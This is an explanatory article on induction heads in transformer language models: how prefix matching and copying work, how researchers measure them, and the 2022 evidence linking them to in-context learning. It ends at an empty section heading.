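# How induction heads reframed in-context learning as prefix matching and copying

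## What in-context learning meant before induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its input to better predict later text, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, if someone types three French words with their English translations and then a fourth French word, the model will often translate the fourth, even though it wasn't trained on that list. The ability became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have disagreed since then about how it works inside the model.

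In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most in-context learning in large models might come from "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Researchers were already measuring in-context learning in two different ways, and a mechanism that explains one of them need not explain the other.

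### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a symbol, a piece of a word or a whole word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens; *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used one of 50,257. A model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. This is called next-token prediction, and it is the only task in pretraining, the long first phase of training on ordinary text.

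The loss measures how well the model predicts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and its unit is the nat. Lower is better, and a correct prediction made with certainty has a loss of zero. If the next token is "rain", a model that gave it a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.61 nats, and a model that gave it 0.30 has a loss of 1.20. A drop of about 0.4 nats always means the probability is one and a half times as high.

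The transformer is the most widely used kind of language model. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Much of the later work on induction heads borrows its description of this process from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In that description, every token position has a "residual stream", which is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, which lets early layers pass information to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

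A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part (often called an MLP) works on each position separately. The attention part moves information from one position to another, and it consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues wrote the output of a single head at position *i* in a form equivalent to this:

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

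Here $x_j$ is the vector at position *j*, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to position *j* when it computes its output for position *i*. The shares add up to one. The numbers $A_{ij}$ determine which positions the head attends to, while the matrices $W_O W_V$ determine what it carries over from them. Explaining what a head does requires checking both, because a head can attend to the right position and carry over nothing useful, or carry over the right kind of information from the wrong position.

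### Three prompts, and two ways of testing a component

Much of the dispute about induction heads is over which kinds of prompt they can handle, and three examples cover most of those kinds.

The repeated random string is a sequence of unrelated tokens that starts again, such as "kite seven under plum oval kite seven under plum". The correct continuation is "oval", and neither grammar nor knowledge of the world helps predict it. The translation list gives foreign words followed by their English translations in the same order, as in "chat, maison, livre, pluie; cat, house, book,", where the next word should be "rain". The capitals prompt is "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the answer, "Cairo", does not appear in it.

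*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) distinguishes extractive tasks, where the exact tokens of the answer appear in the prompt, from abstractive tasks, where they do not and the model has to retrieve them from what it learned in pretraining. The repeated random string is extractive and the capitals prompt is abstractive. The translation list is a more awkward case because the prompt supplies the meaning of the answer ("pluie"), but it counts as abstractive because the English word is missing. Merullo and colleagues applied this test strictly enough that even a change in capitalization made a task abstractive, as when a model had to answer "Brown" after a prompt that mentioned a "brown" sheet of paper.

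To find out which components a model needs for prompts like these, researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention. The first is ablation. Olsson and colleagues "knock out" a head by running the model without it and recording how much worse the predictions get. A common variant replaces the head's output with its average over many texts. Merullo and colleagues ablated feed-forward layers and found that those in the middle and upper part of a model were crucial for abstractive tasks, while removing them did comparatively little damage on extractive ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the two kinds of task differ in more than name. Still, ablation only shows that the model needed a component, not what the component contributed.

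Activation patching works in the opposite direction: it starts from a run that fails and tries to repair it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a clear version. Applied to the capitals prompt, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on many proper lists of countries and capitals, and record the average output of one head at the last token.
2. Run the model on a corrupted list, in which each country has a randomly chosen capital ("Greece: Lima, China: Oslo, Egypt:"), and note the probability of "Cairo".
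3. Run the corrupted list again, but swap in the recorded average for that one head.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3.

If the probability of "Cairo" goes from 0.10 to 0.25, the head has an effect of 0.15 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged these differences over many prompts and tasks, and ranked every head in the model by the result. A model can still answer some questions correctly from a corrupted prompt. Across six tasks, the open model GPT-J was right 39% of the time with shuffled answers in the prompt, on questions it could answer when the examples were correct. Patching therefore measures what a head adds beyond what the model can already guess from a misleading prompt.

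### Performance on tasks, and loss by position

The phrase "in-context learning" became widely used with the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Brown, Mann and colleagues used it to mean specifying a task by giving the model an instruction, some worked examples, or both, and letting it continue the text. In their few-shot setting, the prompt held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new input. They then scored the model's answer, usually by accuracy. The one-shot setting allowed a single example and the zero-shot setting only an instruction. Later researchers concentrated on the few-shot case and often used "in-context learning" to mean only that.

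Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues measured a trained model's average loss at each token position in 1,024-token stretches of ordinary text. The loss fell as a power law, quickly over the first tokens and then more slowly. They discussed this in an appendix under the heading of context dependence. Olsson and colleagues later presented it alongside few-shot learning as a second conception of in-context learning.

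Kaplan and colleagues were unsure why the curve had this shape. They thought it might reflect long-range correlations in language, or something more general about transformers and how they train. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), found a similar decline from frame to frame in video but not in images, where the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. This suggests that a fall in loss with position depends partly on the text, and not only on the model's abilities.

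The loss curve reflects many uses of context that few-shot scores leave out. A model can pick up a document's language, subject, style and the names of the people in it, all of which make later tokens easier to predict even without anything like a worked example. The repeated random string is an extreme case. If its tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257, no predictor can average a loss below 10.8 nats per token (the natural logarithm of 50,257) on the first pass. On the second pass, the loss can drop almost to zero. This is a very large benefit from context on the loss-based measure, though the prompt hardly poses a task in the GPT-3 sense.

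Few-shot scores measure abilities that barely affect the average loss. Lists like the capitals prompt are rare in ordinary text, and only the answers count towards the score, so a model could gain or lose the ability to complete them with almost no visible change in the loss curve. Olsson and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic, which they expect would have a microscopic effect on the curve when it emerged. Few-shot accuracy also includes knowledge the model already had without the examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. Most of that last figure has little to do with learning from examples, so the gain of about seven points seems more informative.

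*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) later proposed treating the two senses of in-context learning as one family. Any sequence in which context lowers the loss in a non-trivial way then involves some in-context learning, whether the model is working out what a pronoun refers to or adopting a role. Few-shot learning is a narrow subset in which the context consists of parallel pairs. This is a reasonable way to organise the vocabulary, but it does not settle questions about mechanism. A component could produce most of the average fall in loss and still contribute very little to a small subset of cases, including the few-shot cases that first drew interest.

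Both usages are still current. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explicitly adopts the loss-based definition, and *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) applies it to models trained only on flips of biased coins, where the only thing to learn from the context is which coin produced it. Olsson and colleagues also chose the loss-based meaning, which they summarised as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They preferred it because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it does not isolate specific behaviours.

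### Recognizing a task or learning one

Until early 2022, most attempts to explain in-context learning focused on few-shot learning and asked whether the model learns anything from the examples. Brown and colleagues deliberately left this question open. They intended their terms to cover both learning a new task from the prompt and recognizing one from training, and they suspected that the answer varied by task. They reasoned that translation must be learned in pretraining, whereas unscrambling words or using a made-up word after seeing its definition looked more like learning from scratch.

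Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the recognition view mathematically. Their example is a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ending with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On their account pretraining documents each have a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, and a model that predicts text well has to infer that concept as it reads. Given a prompt, it in effect averages over the possible concepts θ:

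$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\; p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

Each example shifts the weights $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$. If each example is half as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. Soon only the right concept matters, so the examples select a concept the model already has.

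But prompts are unusual texts. Biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these jumps count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictions still become optimal as examples accumulate, provided that the concepts differ from one another by more than the error the jumps introduce. The proof assumes that the right concept was among those in pretraining, so it does not cover tasks that are really new. The researchers also trained small models on synthetic data with this structure and found in-context learning in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that does not need attention heads to carry information forward.

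In February 2022, Min, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that they had given language models 16 labelled examples of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, then replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and models of up to GPT-3's size, this usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. Performance fell more when they replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences (3 to 16 points in most setups) or the labels with random English words (5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the input). It looked as if the examples mainly showed the model what the inputs, the possible answers and the format were like, and the model supplied the rest.

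Min and colleagues concluded that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if "learning" means picking up the link between inputs and labels, but do learn in the looser sense of adapting to the inputs, labels and format. They noted that their result covers classification and multiple choice, not free generation, and that on one dataset of financial phrases random labels lowered GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points. Random labels are also a mild corruption, since with two options about half of them will be right by chance. When other researchers reversed the labels, classification performance dropped substantially.

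Later work kept both possibilities. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates "task recognition" from "task learning", and *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classes the accounts of Xie and Min as "task identification" and the induction-head account as "string manipulation".

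The two lines of work differ partly in where they started. Xie and colleagues asked what an ideal predictor would do with a prompt, and Min and colleagues asked which features of a prompt matter. Neither group identified a part of the network that performs in-context learning. Elhage and colleagues started by analyzing the network's components. In December 2021, a month after Xie's paper, they studied transformers with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and found heads in the two-layer models that completed repeated sequences.

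## Prefix matching and copying, the two halves of an induction head

An induction head attends to the token right after an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the probability that the token it attends to comes next (copying). Elhage and colleagues worked out from the weights of a small model how attention heads can do both, and found that prefix matching takes two heads in different layers.

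### How two heads find the next token

To decide where to attend, a head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including it. The product of a query and a key is an attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into the attention shares $A_{ij}$:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

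Elhage and colleagues call the computation that produces these scores the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"). The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines how a token changes the predictions once the head attends to it.

Take the repeated random string "kite seven under plum oval kite seven under plum", where the next token should be "oval". The circuit completes it like this:

1. A "previous-token head" in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it, and writes the identity of that earlier token into the residual stream. The position of "oval" now holds its own token and a record that "plum" came before it.
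2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from those records. Its key at "oval" therefore represents "plum".
3. At the end of the string, the induction head's query represents the current token, which is also "plum". The query matches the key at "oval", so the head attends there.
4. The OV circuit takes the token at that position, "oval", and raises its score as the next token.

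Step 2 uses K-composition, where the output of one head feeds into the keys of a later one. (In Q-composition it feeds into the queries.) The identity of the token "oval" doesn't affect steps 2 and 3, because the induction head finds it only through the token before it. Its identity starts to matter when the head copies it.

In Elhage and colleagues' notation, the part of the QK circuit that does this is $\text{Id} \otimes A^{h_{-1}} \otimes W$. The identity matrix Id means that the query uses the current token where it stands. $A^{h_{-1}}$ is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which shifts the information in the keys by one position. $W$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. If the previous-token head attends perfectly, the whole term comes down to looking up one entry in that table:

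$$s_{ij} = W[t_i,\; t_{j-1}]$$

The score depends on the current token $t_i$ and on the token just before the one being scored. If the diagonal entries of $W$ are large, the score is high whenever those two tokens are the same.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a table like this has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarized it with its eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the table is a weighted group of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is the multiplier. In the OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that attending to tokens in the group raises the scores of those same tokens, which is roughly copying. In the QK table $W$, it means that tokens in the group match themselves. A random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, so a head's eigenvalues are unlikely to be almost all positive by chance.

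All the induction heads in their two-layer model scored close to the maximum on both measures. The researchers had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but this did not guarantee the high scores. Strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues, and the selection did not use the OV circuits.

The eigenvalue test can wrongly indicate copying. The matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the second token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues say positive eigenvalues show that a matrix copies "on average", and treat them as strong evidence but not proof. Copying is also common outside induction heads. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads passed the test, and none of them could do induction.

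### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, each key depends only on the token at its position and on the position itself. The string "plum oval kite under plum" should continue with "oval", and "plum kite oval under plum" should continue with "kite". But at the last "plum", a one-layer head can't determine which of the two words followed the first "plum", because neither word's key contains information about the neighbouring words. A head could favour tokens a fixed distance back, but that works only when repetitions are always equally far apart.

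One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in these models attend from the current token to earlier tokens that could plausibly follow it, and raise the scores of those tokens. The heads learn which tokens are plausible from the training data, so this copying doesn't help with random strings. It also causes odd errors. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" also has to raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in", because attending to "keep" raises the same tokens whether the current token is "in" or "at".

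These models come closest to induction with names that split into two tokens at the start of a line. After "R", some heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" (a single token when a space comes before it) and predict "alph". This resembles induction, but it depends on an association learned for that particular name.

Olsson and colleagues later built the missing shift directly into the architecture. They replaced each key with a mixture of itself and the key before it, in a proportion that the model learns:

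$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ(α) is between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, even one layer is enough for prefix matching, so the two-layer requirement comes from the standard transformer rather than from induction itself.

### From attention scores to probabilities

A string of six tokens is enough to show the arithmetic: "seven plum oval kite under plum". Suppose that at the last "plum" an induction head gives "oval" an attention score of 5 and the other five positions a score of 0. The share of attention that goes to "oval" is then

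$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 5e^0} = \frac{148.4}{153.4} \approx 0.97$$

and each of the other positions gets less than 0.01.

Suppose that attending fully to "oval" would add 5 to its logit, the score that the model converts into a next-token probability. The head adds 0.967 × 5, or about 4.84, which multiplies the odds of "oval" by $e^{4.84}$, or about 126. If the rest of the model gave "oval" a probability of 0.02 (odds of 1 to 49), the odds become 126 to 49 and the probability about 0.72. The loss on that token falls from 3.9 nats to 0.3.

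Both halves have to work. If the OV circuit added nothing, "oval" would stay at 0.02 despite getting nearly all the attention. If the OV circuit worked but the head spread its attention evenly over the six positions, "oval" would end up below 0.05, and the head would raise the other words too.

The gap between the scores must be bigger in longer texts. With 500 other positions at 0, a score of 5 attracts 23% of the attention, while a score of 10 attracts 98%. When there was no match, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined mostly attended to a special token at the start of the text and had little effect on the prediction.

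### The 2022 definition

Olsson and colleagues admitted that the earlier paper had been vague about what exactly an induction head was. The name had covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They wanted to study models with up to 13 billion parameters, in which feed-forward layers make it much harder to read a mechanism off the weights, so they defined induction heads by what they do. An induction head is a head that shows both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. (The paper's wording of prefix matching puts the two tokens in the wrong order in places, but it also says that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is clear enough.)

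To measure prefix matching, they generated 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the rarest, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The score is the average share of attention that goes to the right places. It can be written like this, so that a perfect head scores 1:

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in N(i)} A_{ij}$$

$Q$ is the set of positions from the second repeat onwards, and $N(i)$ is the set of positions right after earlier copies of the token at position $i$.

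For copying, they used 25 random tokens without repetition and converted the head's output directly into changes in the logits. They subtracted the average change and set negative values to zero, leaving an amount $u_v$ by which the head raises each token *v*. Apart from a detail of scaling, the score is:

$$\text{copying} = 2\,\frac{u_a}{\sum_{v \in S} u_v} - 1$$

Here *a* is the attended token and $S$ is the set of tokens in the sample. A head that raises only the attended token scores 1, and a head that raises only other tokens scores −1. Olsson and colleagues averaged each score over ten samples.

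They chose random tokens to rule out the simpler copying found in one-layer models. In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Potter" after "Harry" because the two words often go together, without using the fact that they appeared together earlier. In a random sequence, the only clue to the next token is what followed the current token last time. Elhage and colleagues had already tested their heads on random sequences repeated three times, probably the hardest test because nothing in training looks like them.

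The scores form a continuum, and Olsson and colleagues set no cut-off, though they report a clear group of heads that score far above chance. Later researchers have had to pick their own thresholds and versions of the test. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used sequences of 8 to 20 tokens repeated once, and treated a matching score of 0.4 to 0.5 as the sign of a working head, compared with a background level of about 0.1.

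### A pattern, a behaviour or a circuit

People use "induction head" to mean an attention pattern, a behaviour or a circuit. In the attention pattern, each token in a repeated passage attends to the position just after its earlier copy. The behaviour, as defined in 2022, is that pattern plus copying. In the circuit, a previous-token head supplies the keys for a later head that copies.

In small models without feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues found that a head's copying score correlated well with the eigenvalues of its OV circuit, and its prefix-matching score with a measure of how strongly its keys match on the output of previous-token heads. In larger models, researchers usually measure only the attention pattern or the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues used the prefix-matching score alone to track the appearance of induction heads during training.

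Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, ran an early replication, which was published as a comment with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He applied the 2022 definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he repeated the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, almost every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. This is good evidence that the behaviour isn't peculiar to Anthropic's models, but it has the same gap, since it doesn't show which circuit produces the behaviour.

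Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 may use a different, "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. An earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copy and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head's query then shifts the position forward by one, and the head attends to the token there. In the earlier example string, the earlier head would retrieve position 4 at the second "plum", and the induction head would attend to position 5, where "oval" is. This mechanism uses Q-composition and doesn't require any head to record each token's predecessor.

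The pointer-arithmetic mechanism needs position information that one head can move and another can read. GPT-2 makes this possible by adding position to the residual stream. The models in the 2022 paper used position only to compute queries and keys, so a head could not move it from one token to another. The walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* adds that transformers seem able to rederive positions, so these models could in principle build a pointer-arithmetic circuit too, though its author knew of no example.

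Olsson and colleagues give no measurements for the GPT-2 mechanism, so it is unclear how common the mechanism is. But if they are right, a head in GPT-2 can fully meet the behavioural definition without being part of the circuit that Elhage and colleagues described. Removing the previous-token heads would then leave that head's prefix matching largely intact, whereas the same removal should destroy prefix matching in the two-layer models.

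A head can also match prefixes well but copy only weakly. One head in Olsson and colleagues' largest model, which helps to translate between languages, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Another head in the same model, which mainly copied text word for word, scored 0.75 and 0.89. The researchers still counted the translation head as an induction head. They suspected that later layers process its output further, which the copying score would miss because it only measures a head's direct effect on the prediction. A score of 0.20 still means that the head favours the token it attends to, though weakly, since a head that raised all 25 tokens equally would score close to −1. This makes it a borderline case under the definition, though it would clearly qualify if only the attention pattern counted.

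Chen and colleagues came across the difference while looking for the training data that produces induction heads. They used influence functions, which estimate how giving more weight to one training example would change some quantity in the model. Their quantity was how much a head directly raises the logit of the token to be copied:

$$f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\big\langle r_t,\; W_U[:,y_t]\big\rangle$$

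In this formula, $r_t$ is the head's output at position *t*, and $y_t$ is the token that followed the last earlier copy of the current token. $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and the average is over $M$ repeated random sequences. The researchers then retrained small models with the most influential examples duplicated or removed, to see whether induction heads formed earlier or later.

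As a check, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with a probe that measured only whether the head attended to the right token. The examples it picked out were less effective. They concluded that the copying weights carry information about what promotes induction heads, and that a probe for matching alone misses it. The evidence is indirect because it concerns which data help a head form, not what a finished head does. Still, their main measure of success was a prefix-matching score. If they also used that score for this comparison, accounting for copying helped predict how the attention pattern grew, which would suggest that the two halves develop together.

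### How much of the matching is literal

The four-step account describes exact matching of a single token. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported a test of how much of the heads' behavior this explains. His team trained two-layer models without feed-forward layers and found the expected pairs, often with just one previous-token head and one induction head. They then replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealized one and checked how much of the head's usefulness remained.

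They measured this as a share of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. If removing a head raised the loss by 0.100 and idealizing its attention raised it by 0.035, the idealized version would have recovered 65% of the difference.

| Idealized attention pattern | Loss difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head: always the previous token | 99% |
| Induction head: exact one-token matches, otherwise the first token | about 65% |
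| Induction head: the same, plus two-token matches | about 75% |

The previous-token head does almost exactly what its name suggests, but the induction head fits its description less closely. Exact matching of one token accounts for about two thirds of its value, and matching two tokens in a row (so that "under plum" counts for more than "plum" alone) adds another tenth, leaving about a quarter unexplained. The team also noticed that the head's OV circuit did some fuzzy matching between tokens with similar meanings. The comment gives few details about the models or the text, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. But it shows that literal matching is an incomplete description of induction heads even in about the simplest models that can have them.

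A stricter method, causal scrubbing, led to a similar conclusion. It starts with a hypothesis about which inputs matter to a component and replaces the component's other inputs with values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before. Researchers tested the two induction heads of a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, using tokens after which induction tends to be useful. Replacing all of the heads' inputs with values from an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then measured how much of that increase went away when they kept only the inputs that mattered under each hypothesis.

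The textbook account makes three claims about the inputs, and they held up unequally:

- The copied information comes only from the attended token (90% recovered).
- The keys come only from the previous-token head, looking exactly one position back (79%).
- The queries come only from the current token (51%).

With all three restrictions applied at once, the model recovered just 35%. This is consistent with Redwood's 65% because one experiment swapped in a simplified attention pattern, while the other cut off the information the head uses to compute its pattern.

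The researchers then loosened the hypothesis. They let the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens and accounted for what the other first-layer heads usually contribute. Some of those heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has much the same effect as attending to the token itself. These changes brought the figure to 86%. Allowing for some irregularities in the previous-token head, such as attending differently after an apostrophe or the word "a", raised it to 89%. Most of what the induction heads do therefore still looks like induction, but they match on more context than a single token.

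Elhage and colleagues' own model was also more complicated than they first reported. Their original diagram showed the induction heads depending on a single first-layer head, but after publication they found a bug in the code behind it. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues allowed for this in their definition, which mentions "current and/or recent tokens", and noted that induction heads often match loosely on several preceding tokens at once.

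## The 2022 argument that induction heads do most in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues built their main hypothesis on this looser kind of matching. They proposed that large models contain circuits that work in much the same way as the two-layer induction circuit, but that look for earlier text resembling the current text and complete it by analogy:

$$[A^*][B^*]\;\ldots\;[A] \to [B], \qquad A^* \approx A,\;\; B^* \approx B$$

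They suggested that these circuits do most of the in-context learning in large models. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect, and gave six arguments, which come down to four premises:

1. In-context learning is the fall in a model's loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.
2. Most of this fall appears abruptly early in training, just as induction heads form.
3. Changing when induction heads can form, or removing them, changes the fall to match.
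4. What holds in small models also holds in large ones.

The study covered 34 transformers, each trained once, and included more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Twelve of the models were small, with one to six layers, and six of these had no feed-forward layers. Another six were "full-scale", ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The rest were versions of the small models trained only on internet books, a few models with smeared keys, and ordinary models for comparison.

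### Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500

To get what they called the "in-context learning score", Olsson and colleagues ran each model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and averaged its loss at each position. The score is the token-loss difference:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Their formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, but they report the results as positive amounts, so a higher number means more benefit from context. Token 500 is near the end of the texts, and by token 50 the language and type of document are usually clear. They admitted that the choice of both tokens was somewhat arbitrary.

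They preferred this measure to few-shot accuracy because it is more general, though it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour. They called few-shot learning a "micro" perspective and loss a "macro" one, and said that general loss correlates on average with performance on specific tasks.

But Δ is a difference between two losses, and a model can get much better at every position without changing it. If one model's loss is lower than another's by the same amount *c* at both positions, then

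$$(L_{50} - c) - (L_{500} - c) = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

and the two models get the same score. A correlation between loss and few-shot accuracy is therefore little reason to expect one between Δ and few-shot accuracy.

### The phase change

Δ was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there. The paper's technical details list the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. In the large models, it came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. At 0.15 nats, a typical next token gets about 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, compared with about 1.5 times at 0.4 nats. Olsson and colleagues called this transition a "phase change" and compared it to melting ice.

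The jump doesn't depend on the choice of positions 50 and 500. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving at around token 50, but after the phase change it kept falling at later positions. If the loss fell evenly with the logarithm of position, a drop of 0.4 nats over a tenfold increase in context would be about 0.12 nats per doubling.

Induction heads formed during the same period of training. The researchers tracked every head's prefix-matching score, and in models with two or more layers, some scores rose sharply just as Δ did. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never showed much of a fall in loss from early to late tokens.

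The training curve also has a bump in this window, the only place where the loss briefly falls faster instead of levelling off. The curve averages over so many tokens that a bump this large implies a widespread change in the model's predictions. To look at that change more directly, the researchers recorded each model's loss on the same 10,000 tokens at successive points in training, then reduced these losses to their two main dimensions of variation. The models' paths through this two-dimensional space turned sharply during the phase change.

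In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, most of the changes in prediction during the phase change involved repeated text. Models got much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that appears several times. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This error is good evidence for copying, since a general improvement in language ability shouldn't make "Potter" harder to predict.

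Olsson and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that two sharp transitions would coincide by chance in so many models. More than 75% of the final Δ formed in this window, but they gave two reasons against naively crediting induction heads with that share.

Induction heads and the fall in loss may have a common cause. The phase change might be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction heads to form, along with any other mechanism that needs several heads to work together.

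A constant Δ also doesn't imply a constant mechanism. Predictions at token 50 keep improving throughout training, so keeping predictions at token 500 better by the same margin probably gets harder and may require new mechanisms. The researchers therefore thought the case for induction heads was stronger at the phase change than at the end of training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also checked whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have caused the jump, and found none that coincided with it. This is a little less clear for the small models, because their learning rate was still ramping up until 1.5 billion tokens, and the jump happened between 1 and 3 billion. But one-layer models went through the same ramp without a phase change, so the ramp alone can't cause one.

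Another weakness is that each model was trained only once, and all except the models trained on books saw the same tokens in the same order. The shared timing could partly reflect the shared data. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with a different random starting point each time. The point at which a model first correctly continued a simple repeated sequence of numbers varied widely between runs of the same size. Larger models learned to do this earlier on average. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did.

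The probability of the correct number jumped at different times in different runs, but always as a few heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear patterns, including attending to the previous token and copying. Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads and inserted them into the last version of the model saved before the jump. This recovered most of the new ability. The result strengthens the link between these attention patterns and the ability to repeat text, since it holds across many runs. However, it concerns literal repetition, while the 2022 claim was about the whole fall in loss over ordinary text.

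### Moving the phase change with smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues then intervened on the models themselves. They gave small models smeared keys, which make prefix matching possible in a single layer. If $q_i$ is the query at position *i* and σ(α) is the learned share of a token's own key in the mixture, the attention score becomes

$$s'_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha)\, q_i^\top k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, q_i^\top k_{j-1}$$

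The first term measures how well the query matches the token at position *j*, and the second measures how well it matches the token at position *j* − 1. A head that learns a small σ(α) mostly matches on the preceding token, as an induction head must.

This example uses the string "seven plum oval kite under plum" again, with a product of 10 for a query and a key from the same word and 0 for all other pairs. If σ(α) is 0.2, the last "plum" gives "oval" a score of 8, each "plum" a score of 2 and the other words 0. After the softmax, "oval" receives more than 99% of the attention, without using another layer.

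The researchers made two predictions in advance. If induction heads are the main source of the fall in loss, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results fitted the first prediction. The one-layer model went through a phase change, the two-layer model went through its own sooner than an ordinary one, and the induction heads formed at the new time too. (The paper's text also mentions "larger models", but its smeared-key results cover only one and two layers.)

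This is better evidence than timing alone, though the intervention isn't very precise. Smeared keys let every head use the preceding token, so some of the improvement could come from heads detecting particular word pairs learned in training, whether or not anything in the text repeats. *Momentum Attention* (2026) describes another design that gives a single layer access to the previous token, which also produced behaviour like induction. This suggests that information about the previous token is the main thing a single layer lacks, but it doesn't show what else a model might do with that information.

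Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning in transformers, and that bigger models may well have other mechanisms. Induction heads aren't necessary for in-context learning outside transformers. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs did better at it than their transformers on synthetic data. Olsson and colleagues suspected that this data didn't suit transformers, and expected transformers to do better on natural text, with induction heads as a major reason.

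### Removing heads from small models

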